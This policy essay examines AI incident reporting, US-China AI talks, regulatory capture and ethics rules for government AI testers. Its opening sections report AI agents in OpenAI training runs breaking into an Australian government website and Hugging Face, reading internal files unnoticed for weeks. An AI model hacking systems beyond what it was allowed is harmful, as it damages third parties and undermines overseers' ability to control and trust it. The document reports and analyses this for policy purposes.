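Australian officials took nine days to tell the prime minister's office about the breach, and they could have been faster. OpenAI accounts for the other 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only while reviewing old training runs, after its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It then waited 29 days before writing to the Australian government.

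Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government would probably not have learned of the breach if OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found.

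Once the agency had the email, its staff confirmed the weakness with their own testers and searched their logs for any activity beyond what OpenAI had described. They could not use those logs to check the AI agent's instructions, its reasoning or any other targets it tried, because that information was in OpenAI's records.

The company's account also reached the responsible minister before her own staff had finished checking it. OpenAI's email reported "no evidence" that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. Eight days later, while the agency was still reviewing its logs, a briefing gave the minister much the same assurance in nearly the same words. Read literally, the briefing was even more reassuring than the email, because it listed "data" among the things that nobody had evidence of the agent accessing, although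 OpenAI had admitted that the agent read internal program files. The assurance about patients may well be right.

Australia's AI Safety Institute had little chance to help. Its general manager contacted the agency only after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved the institute. "We will get asked when they were advised," the aide wrote. The agency's security chief replied that his staff had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. That was sensible for a breach of one website, but it meant that the people best placed to ask about the model were the last to be involved.

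Officials did not want OpenAI to control the publicity either. The security chief planned to seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. This could be useful to a government that might have to explain an incident to its allies, but it would also give each side a veto over what the public learned.

OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work, Kwon said, and this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is the company's own account of its system. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites, but Australia had no quick way to confirm this.

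The government is considering a rule that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI supports the idea. Such a rule could have cut the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it could not have made the company find the breach sooner unless it also required monitoring. EU law already makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents without undue delay, though it is less clear how far this covers a model that a company is still testing internally.

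### Warning another government

The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. Each government can share only what it knows, and the Australian dates suggest that might be little.

Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company's billing system on 1 March. On 20 March, Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to an American data centre, and Beijing uses the channel to ask for an explanation. If the developer worked at the pace OpenAI did in the Medicare case, it would discover the breach about 24 April and notify no one until 23 May. Washington could truthfully reply on 20 March that it knew of no attack, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same answer.

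If the developer reported the breach within 48 hours, Washington could warn Beijing on 3 March, before the Chinese engineers noticed anything. The warning would be much more convincing then, because a deliberate attacker has little reason to announce itself. The channel's usefulness would therefore depend heavily on how quickly companies detect and report their own failures.

Even a government that promptly warned the other of a breach would have to show that it was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. In the invented case, the best evidence would be the developer's record of what it had told the agent to do. American officials would need to obtain that record, understand it and convince Beijing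 that nobody had altered it. If they relied on the company's summary, they would be presenting a private firm's defence of itself as a national assurance. The Chinese government would face the same doubts if it reported on a Chinese developer.

The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A broad definition could therefore fill the channel with minor cases, while a narrow one could miss cases like Australia's, which the agency classed as "low" impact though it reached the prime minister's office. Both governments would probably leave much of the sorting to the companies, which see the incidents first. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best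 option to contain chip row*.

### What one government can vouch for to another

Under a treaty on dangerous models, governments would have to vouch for more than incidents. If a foreign delegation asks whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid, a government that has tested the model can say which version its staff examined, what they tried and how often the model succeeded, and it can answer follow-up questions. A government that has read only the developer's report can say that the company reported a low risk, and perhaps that the law punishes false reports, but it cannot vouch for the company's assessment itself.

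A government that has tested a model may be unable to share the result because it promised the developer confidentiality or classified the result. Other governments would then have only its word, which they might discount if the company is an important national exporter. They might trust a British result on an American model more, because Britain has less to gain from the model's sales.

Governments can share testing methods more easily than test results, because a method need not reveal a company's secrets. Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to discuss best practices for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese and American testers used similar methods, each side would better understand the other's assurances, though it would still have to trust that the tests had taken place as described.

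Allied governments share more with each other. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology also provides for staff exchanges and adds work on common ways of measuring models. As more American testing becomes classified, sharing will probably follow existing intelligence alliances, so Britain and Australia would likely see more than Kenya or Brazil.

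Sharing test results can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose UK AISI tests a model, finds no dangerous ability and shares the result with three allies. At a summit, all four delegations report that the model seems safe. If the model does have a dangerous ability, and a test like this misses it 20% of the time, four independent tests would all miss it only 0.16% of the time. But only one test was run, so the chance that all four delegations are wrong is still 20%. The developer's choice of which version AISI could test, and for how long, would also affect all four reports.

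### Governments without a frontier developer

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to ask and no institute to which developers would give access. They have a few other sources of evidence, but most of these rely on information from the companies.

A government can learn about AI models from an ally that tests them. Australia and Britain signed an agreement in May 2026 under which their institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and risks and on good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia can therefore learn from British testers who have seen the models, but what they can pass on still depends on what the companies let them see and disclose. An agreement between the two governments cannot change that by itself.

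A government can also approach a developer directly. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to exchange information on the methods companies use to evaluate their models, according to AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Japanese officials who understand those methods will read a company's report more critically. But they will know more about how Anthropic tests its models than about whether a particular result is right.

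For many countries, the most accessible source is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which governments commissioned to give them a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. A small foreign ministry could not assemble a comparable group. The writers can weigh a company's claims against academic research and rival companies' claims.

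The experts reviewed existing evidence and did not test models themselves, so they depended on the companies wherever only the companies had data. For example, they found that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the developers' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is useful to a government that had never heard of the tests, and it is more credible because the companies were reporting something awkward about their products. But the companies designed the tests and decided what "could not rule out" meant. A minister who cites the report is therefore relying on independent scientists' interpretation of evidence that the companies produced.

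The report also goes out of date quickly. It came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos, so a minister could not use it to learn about that model.

Open-weight models are the main exception. A university or ministry with enough computing power and a few skilled people can download one, test it for as long as it likes and publish all its results. A country that did this would have first-hand evidence to bring to a negotiation, and no company could withdraw its access. It could also compare its results with CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 to judge how far to trust its own testers. It would still know little about the strongest closed models, which proposals for release limits usually concern.

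## Do negotiating positions follow what the companies want?

A former company employee's views, or a developer's control over testing, matter to other countries only if they change what a government proposes, accepts or refuses. Governments rarely explain fully why they took a position, so outsiders mostly compare what the companies asked for with what the government did. The two often match, but that doesn't prove influence, because a company and a government can want the same thing for different reasons.

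### What would count as proof

Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) starts from the difficulty scholars have had in demonstrating capture. Several generations of them have found partial correlations, and his standard asks for more. In outline, it turns his and Moss's definition of capture into three things to establish:

1. A model of the public interest that others could contest.
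2. Industry intent and action.
3. A policy shift away from that public interest and toward the industry's interest, with the industry's action plausibly causing much of it.

Carpenter, writing on the economics site ProMarket, suggests using statutes as a stand-in for the public interest. Capture then means special interests have pushed policy away from what the law intended. No statute specifies what a president should accept at a summit, so the nearest equivalent is what the government had said or accepted before the companies made their case.

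Some researchers have used a looser test for capture. Wallach describes a study of American transport rules from 2002 to 2005 by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee. She inferred capture when an industry took a disproportionate part in rulemaking and consistently influenced the results. Wallach objects that her data would look the same whether businesses had captured the agency or won the argument fairly.

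When companies disagree, a match between a government's position and a company's is even weaker evidence of influence. Suppose a government ignores the companies and tosses a coin to decide whether to support a proposal at each of six summits. If all the companies oppose every proposal, the government has a 1 in 64 chance of siding with them all six times. If the companies are divided at every summit, the government will side with at least one company every time.

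The three views of expertise dependence also lead to different predictions. If dependence pulls positions toward the companies, a government should drift toward the developers that supply its staff, models and test results, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than toward chipmakers or investors. If governments need the companies' knowledge, the governments that have it should get terms closer to their own aims. If leaders set the positions, the positions should change when the leader does, but not when only the companies' wishes change.

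### France and Mistral

Talks on the EU's AI Act nearly broke down in late 2023 over rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT. In December 2022, France had accepted a joint position of EU governments that put some duties on general-purpose AI. In November 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in a paper that opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI, a Paris developer founded in April 2023, wanted much the same. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than models.

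Mistral had good access to the French government. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, had become a shareholder in the company and an adviser to it, and he campaigned publicly against strict rules. He and Mensch also sat on the committee that the government set up in September 2023 to advise it on generative AI.

There is evidence that Mistral tried to influence France's position, and that the position changed. It is harder to show that Mistral caused the change. President Emmanuel Macron had long wanted European companies to rival the American ones. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, but Italy signed the same paper without a developer of similar standing.

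O's shares don't settle whether the negotiating position follows what the companies want either. Wallach recounts a study of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Some of its officials had taken bribes and excessive gifts, but its priority, producing more energy, had broad public support, so the misconduct didn't prove that the officials' relationship with the industry had produced the policy.

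People also disagree about which rules would have served the public interest. Binding duties might have protected Europeans from dangerous models, while lighter ones might have helped Europe keep a developer of its own. The case for lighter duties looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft about three weeks after France finally accepted the Act.

France's negotiating position on the AI Act was closer to Mistral's than the final agreement was. The Act puts duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. But it exempts open-source models from some of the lighter duties, which suited Mistral.

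### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, an observer in the talks, wanted the treaty to cover governments' own use of AI and let each country choose whether to extend it to private companies. Other negotiators, including the European Commission, resisted a broad exemption for companies.

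Under the resulting compromise, countries must address the risks from private companies, but they can either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". The United States signed in September 2024.

An exemption for private companies obviously helps them. It is much harder to establish what they asked for, because the drafting group was open only to governments that might join the agreement. Campaigners blamed the United States for their own exclusion. Without evidence of what the companies did, the case fails the second part of Carpenter's standard, however well the result suited them.

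The US government also had its own reasons for its position. The Biden administration relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies at home, and Congress had passed no general AI law. American negotiators would have had trouble promising other countries that US developers would meet obligations the government could not impose on them.

Former company employees at the US safety institute can't have produced the American position, because negotiators were already seeking the exemption in January 2024, when the institute had no director. The companies may still have influenced the position indirectly. They had agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, which made voluntary rules look like the normal way to govern AI.

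### The refusals in Paris

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. The declaration was not binding, so neither country was protecting its companies from new legal duties.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also argued that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. David Sacks later made a similar charge against Anthropic.

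Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks of rapidly improving models. Other companies had more reason to welcome Vance's speech, so the American refusal matched what part of the industry wanted.

The strongest evidence about the American position comes from comparing summits. The United States signed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but not the one at Paris in 2025. The important change between Seoul and Paris was that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The government's dependence on developers grew if it changed at all, since its safety institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in that period.

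Wallach describes a study of mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer that offers a similar explanation for lenient regulation. They found that enforcement changed with the political climate, and they called the lenient periods "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". Better officials would not necessarily have changed such a policy, because voters had chosen the people responsible for it.

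The companies may have followed the president too. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the new administration for relief from state AI laws. When a government turns against regulation, a company has good reason to ask for less of it, so their positions may match because the company changed its own.

The British government gave different reasons, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. It denied that it was following Washington.

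Those reasons fit the outlook of the government's safety institute. Three days after the summit, the government renamed it the AI *Security* Institute and announced a memorandum with Anthropic. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the prime minister adopted his institute's view of the risks, adopted that of a company he wanted to work with, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

### The EU code of practice

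The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the AI Act. It is not a negotiating position, but 27 governments and a large industry had a stake in it. The drafts are public, so readers can see how the text changed, which they can't do with a minister's private instructions.

Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the drafting, and around 1,000 people and organisations took part. The Commission also arranged separate workshops where the developers met the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the developers had privileged access.

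Some of the text moved in a direction companies would have liked. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the main risks developers had to assess, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could consider. The final code still required developers to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

The companies disagreed about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral's chief executive had joined dozens of other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

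Moss and Carpenter conclude in their book that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". In the code, developers got more of what they wanted on discrimination than on outside evaluation, so a single verdict on the whole text would hide that difference. Under Yackee's test, the developers' disproportionate access and the softer passages would be evidence of capture. Carpenter's standard would also require proof that the chairs gave up a good rule because the companies wanted them to. The chairs might instead have decided that discrimination was a matter for other parts of the Act.

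The drafters also needed the companies' expertise. A rule on outside evaluation has to specify how much access evaluators get and when a developer can skip the evaluation, and few people who had never run such a test could write it well. The developers therefore had the most influence over provisions that required their knowledge, and no president or prime minister was likely to check the wording.

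### What the companies asked for in 2026

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. On 23 September, the two men briefed the UN Security Council.

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's requests without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promised to slow down alone. The other two requests required rivals or governments to agree, which made them easier to support.

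A company that asks for limits may also expect to gain from them. Wallach gives the example of Philip Morris, which lobbied in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. The company may have wanted rules that would keep new competitors out. Similarly, an agreement to slow AI development could protect the companies already leading.

Meta was less enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. By November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay on 22 November doubting that people could keep control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are, and asking AI researchers to leave the "default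 path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's essay, as VOA describes it, did not ask governments for either.

Nvidia sells computing power to the developers, so slower AI development could reduce its sales. But its best-documented requests to the government were for permission to sell chips to China.

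Investors such as Sacks mostly opposed strict rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opened in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backed it. A government trying to do what OpenAI wanted could therefore have followed either Altman's public statements or Brockman's donations.

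A similar split appears in a well-known story of regulatory capture. In 1927, the American government declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who feared competition. Wallach reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found the broadcasters divided, with some among the strongest supporters of expansion. Radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had opposed it for their own reasons.

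The 2026 record is just as mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all signed the White House accord on 29 September, although they disagreed over pacing. The accord required so little of them that their signatures are weak evidence of which international limits they would accept.

### The September agreement with Beijing

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI in 2026 during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the AI talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

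At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Chinese and American accounts of the agreement were similar. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the dialogue will cover risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites a White House fact sheet that describes it the same way.

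Berkowitz writes that some observers compared the US-China AI safety channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but that neither government had explained which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

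The agreement came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay and gave him a small part of the global cooperation he had asked for. He probably did not cause it, since Bessent was already working on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments an obvious reason to worry about accidents.

Trump did not present the channel as a step toward slower development. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in a report by the news agency AFP, published in The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks. Chan also thought an AI arms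 control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump also had commercial reasons to keep the talks friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that the year's summits had also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and that the trade truce would expire on 10 January 2027. Agreeing to an incident channel was a small concession. It did not require any developer to train its models more slowly, and it will work only if the companies report what their systems do.

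### Trump's refusal in November

On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

Xi asked the United States and China to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

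Within days Trump sounded more flexible. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That condition could suit investors, as well as most governments that wanted an agreement requiring little change.

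The firmest limit the leaders agreed on, according to Bessent, was that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. Such a promise might change how armed forces use a model, but it would not limit what a developer could train or release.

The United States refused international rules that might restrain the industry, but it was willing to cooperate on protecting it. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech, it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, 2026).

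This looks like what a government that put the industry first would do. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had supplied much of the American government's expertise, had just asked for more cooperation on pacing. If their former staff and voluntary testing agreements had persuaded the government to share their views, Trump's position should have moved toward more cooperation.

Bessent explained the refusal to slow down with an argument that companies had often used. He told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Industry witnesses had told senators much the same in 2023 and 2024. The argument remained useful to the government after two of the leading developers began asking for a slower pace.

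If politicians learned this argument from the industry, the companies' influence lasted after they changed their own minds, and comparing the government's position only with the companies' latest statements will miss it. But Trump, like the senators, may have worried about China before the companies gave him a reason to.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia had argued against strict controls and Anthropic for them, so the government now agreed with Anthropic on one international question while refusing its request on another.

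The timing counts against the view that Nvidia controlled the policy. The department acted four days after Jensen Huang resigned and a week before Nvidia's board reinstated him. Even then, the company kept its permission to sell the H200, a less advanced chip, to China under licence. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The smuggling allegations probably mattered more than any change in what the companies wanted.

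The November refusal is therefore good evidence against the view that dependence pulls positions toward the companies, but it has limits.

- Trump spoke only 68 days after Amodei published his essay. Kwak's cultural capture would probably work too slowly to carry a new opinion to the president in ten weeks.
- Amodei and Altman may have wanted pacing less than they said. Both men could support a global agreement knowing that Trump was unlikely to negotiate one, and OpenAI's president was paying for candidates who wanted light rules.
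- By then the White House had sidelined CAISI. An official whom nobody consults cannot pass on a company's views, so the case says little about countries such as Britain, where the safety institute has more influence.

### The cases against the three views

| Case | Dependence pulls positions toward the companies | Governments need the companies' knowledge | Leaders set the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
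| France and the AI Act, 2023 | Partly fits: Mistral's chief executive advised the government | Partly fits: France had no safety institute to check Mistral's claims | Fits: Macron wanted a European rival to American developers |
| American exemption in the Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Poor fit: the US institute barely existed | Little bearing | Fits: Biden relied on voluntary commitments at home |
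| American refusal in Paris, 2025 | Poor fit: the position changed while ties to developers continued | Little bearing | Fits: the president had changed |
| British refusal in Paris, 2025 | Fits: the reasons matched the outlook of the institute and Anthropic | Fits: informed officials could object to vague text | Fits: the prime minister wanted good relations with Trump |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Fits: developers had special access and some passages softened | Fits: drafters needed to know how testing works | Poor fit: outside experts led the drafting |
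| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Fits: it suited companies that wanted cooperation | Fits: companies see most incidents first | Fits: both leaders wanted to avoid a crisis |
| American refusal of global regulation, 2026 | Poor fit: OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for cooperation on pacing | Partly fits: Washington had sidelined its testers | Fits: Trump wanted to preserve the American lead |

None of these cases meets all three parts of Carpenter's standard. France comes closest, because Mistral's lobbying and the change in the French position are both on record, but Macron might have taken the same position without Mistral.

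The British refusal in Paris and the incident channel fit all three views, so they don't help in choosing between them. The French case helps only a little, because Macron hoped the company that advised the government would succeed, and nobody can tell whether he valued its advice or its prospects.

The American refusals of 2025 and 2026 best show whether US positions follow the companies or the president, and both times the position followed the president. When the US refused in Paris in 2025, it had a new president, but the government's ties to developers had not changed. By the 2026 refusal in Shenzhen, developers had changed their request, but the president had not changed his mind.

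By contrast, the code of practice is evidence that companies' expertise gives them influence. Political leaders had little to do with most of its wording, and developers helped write it because of their knowledge. The developers lost several arguments, but outsiders without that knowledge would have found it hard to take part in them.

These results are compatible if leaders decide whether to accept limits and people with technical knowledge decide their content. American talks on AI have mostly stopped at the leaders' decision, so companies have had little detailed text to influence. Bessent said only that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing models. If the two governments go on to write common methods, companies may have more to influence, and the EU's experience with the code would then be a better guide than Trump's speech in Shenzhen.

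## Which safeguards exist, and what each one protects against

A safeguard usually addresses only one way companies can influence a national position. Rules about shareholdings, for example, would not have stopped Trump from phoning Jensen Huang, and a power to demand OpenAI's models would not change what a former OpenAI employee considers dangerous. Most safeguards now in force concern officials' money and careers.

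### Officials' shares, old employers and next jobs

American federal employees face the most detailed rules. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars them from working on a government matter that would affect their own finances or those of a company that has promised them a job. An official with such a conflict can sell her shares, stay out of the matter or ask for a written waiver.

The statute applies only to a "particular matter", which includes decisions about one company and rules aimed at a small group of companies, but not broad policy that affects many different interests. A CAISI tester with shares in a developer would have to stay out of evaluations of that developer, and probably out of work on a treaty threshold that only five or six developers would reach. She could still help write a national strategy on AI and economic growth, even though that strategy might determine the government's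 position on the treaty.

For a year after leaving a company, even if she has sold her shares in it, an official should normally avoid matters to which the company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. An ethics official can still let her take part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, the period is two years if the company made her an extraordinary payment before she joined the government. The head of her agency can waive the two-year restriction after finding that the payment was too small to raise reasonable doubts.

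Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an official who is looking for work to stay out of particular matters that would directly and predictably affect a company she hopes to join. This addresses the leniency toward future employers that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, but only once she starts looking.

An official who leaves the government can take a job at an AI developer immediately. Post-employment laws limit what former officials do in the new job, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a legal teaching text. Former officials may not represent private clients in matters they handled in office, and senior officials have a cooling-off period, usually a year, during which they may not lobby their old agency. A former CAISI tester could still tell OpenAI how government testers think from her first day there, provided she disclosed nothing confidential.

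The rules are looser for special government employees, who work no more than 130 days a year and are often outside advisers. The statute on shareholdings applies to them with some exceptions, but companies may keep paying them. David Sacks had this status as Trump's AI adviser, and the White House gave him written waivers for some of his technology investments.

### One hire under American and British rules

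Suppose CAISI offers a two-year job to a tester at developer A. She holds 4,000 restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share only if she still works for the developer when it vests. A thousand vest every six months and each share is worth $300, so the move could cost her $1.2 million on top of a cut in salary.

Employees usually lose their unvested units when they resign, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The tester might keep them by taking leave instead, but another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outsiders to top up a federal salary. In an opinion of 3 March 2026, the Justice Department accepted that units awarded before someone joins the government can keep vesting while she serves. The Office of Government Ethics' *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) summarises the opinion as concluding that such vesting does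 not violate the statute "as a facial matter", so a particular arrangement still could.

The question came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Its US Tech Force programme brings early-career engineers into federal agencies, along with managers from more than 20 companies. These companies include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*. OPM expects to use the opinion for other programmes, so CAISI might hire the tester on these terms.

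Britain leaves more to the hiring department. Officials must declare shareholdings and other business interests that they could further through their position, and the department decides whether they must sell those interests or stay off certain work. When they leave, the Business Appointment Rules may require them to ask permission before taking a new job.

The government closed the committee that advised on the most senior cases in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now handles top officials, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards handles former ministers, and departments handle everyone else. The government can ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay, but the rules are still not legally binding.

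| Question | US, after resigning from A | US, on leave from A | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she keep the unvested units? | Usually not | Yes, $1.2 million over two years | Usually not, unless A lends her to the government |
| Can she test A's models? | Not while she holds A's shares, and normally not for a year after leaving A | Not without a waiver | Her department decides |
| Can she advise on a treaty threshold for frontier models? | Probably not while she holds A's shares | Probably not without a waiver | Her department decides |
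| Can she return to A afterwards? | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Yes, but for about a year she may need permission, sometimes with a waiting period |

If an employee on leave from developer A received $600,000 a year in its shares while working for the government that tests it, keeping her away from A's models would remove only part of the conflict, because delaying developer B's release could also raise the value of A. The conflict-of-interest statute would cover her work on B's models only if the effect on A would be direct and predictable.

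But forbidding such arrangements would leave the government with fewer recruits. OPM called the problem "an existential challenge", since almost anyone it wanted from the private sector would hold deferred pay of this kind. The Justice Department also warned against "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. If the government instead replaced the tester's lost units, it would pay her $600,000 a year. For 15 experts, that would cost $9 million, almost all of CAISI's annual $10 million.

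Waivers are a weak point in the American system because political appointees can issue them. POGO, a watchdog group, complained about waivers given to Mina Hsiang, who ran the US Digital Service under President Biden. The waivers had let her keep several assets that the government later said posed conflicts. Four weeks after taking the job, she sold her stake in an AI defence contractor for between $500,000 and $1 million, at least ten times its reported value.

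In August, CREW, another watchdog group, asked OPM's inspector general to investigate the agency's director, Scott Kupor, who is in charge of recruitment. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) alleges that Kupor had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. The allegation alone does not establish that he broke the law.

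EU officials may not handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of work. For the first year, former senior officials also may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

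The AI Act sets a stricter standard for its scientific panel, whose experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. Members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. The Act does not say how long someone must have been out of the industry to count as independent, so the Commission has to decide whether, for example, a candidate who left a developer last year qualifies.

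### Why cooling-off periods do little against cultural capture

A lobbying ban on former officials makes them less useful to companies, which weakens one reason for officials to be lenient while in office. It does little about a government tester who sincerely believes that the company she used to work for has the right threshold for danger, because she brought that belief with her and the ban applies only after she leaves.

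Kwak thinks longer bans might weaken the ties between regulators and companies, but he doubts that any rule can remove the ordinary wish to get on with people. He cites offshore drilling inspectors in Louisiana, who had grown up in the same towns and worked on the same platforms as the people they inspected, so a waiting period would not have ended their friendships.

Kwak also suggests that an industry may treat material reward and cultural influence as alternatives. If the law makes bribes and similar rewards harder to use, cultural influence becomes more important.

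A waiting period between working at an AI company and joining the government would come closer to addressing the problem, because it would give people time away from their former colleagues' assumptions. But the knowledge that made them worth hiring would go out of date in the meantime, and the government would have to find people who could afford to wait.

### Testing powers, publication and outside evaluators

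If a government can examine a model itself, its officials don't have to trust a former colleague's account of it. The EU's powers to demand access already reduce its dependence on the companies' goodwill, and some members of Congress want similar powers for the United States.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release.

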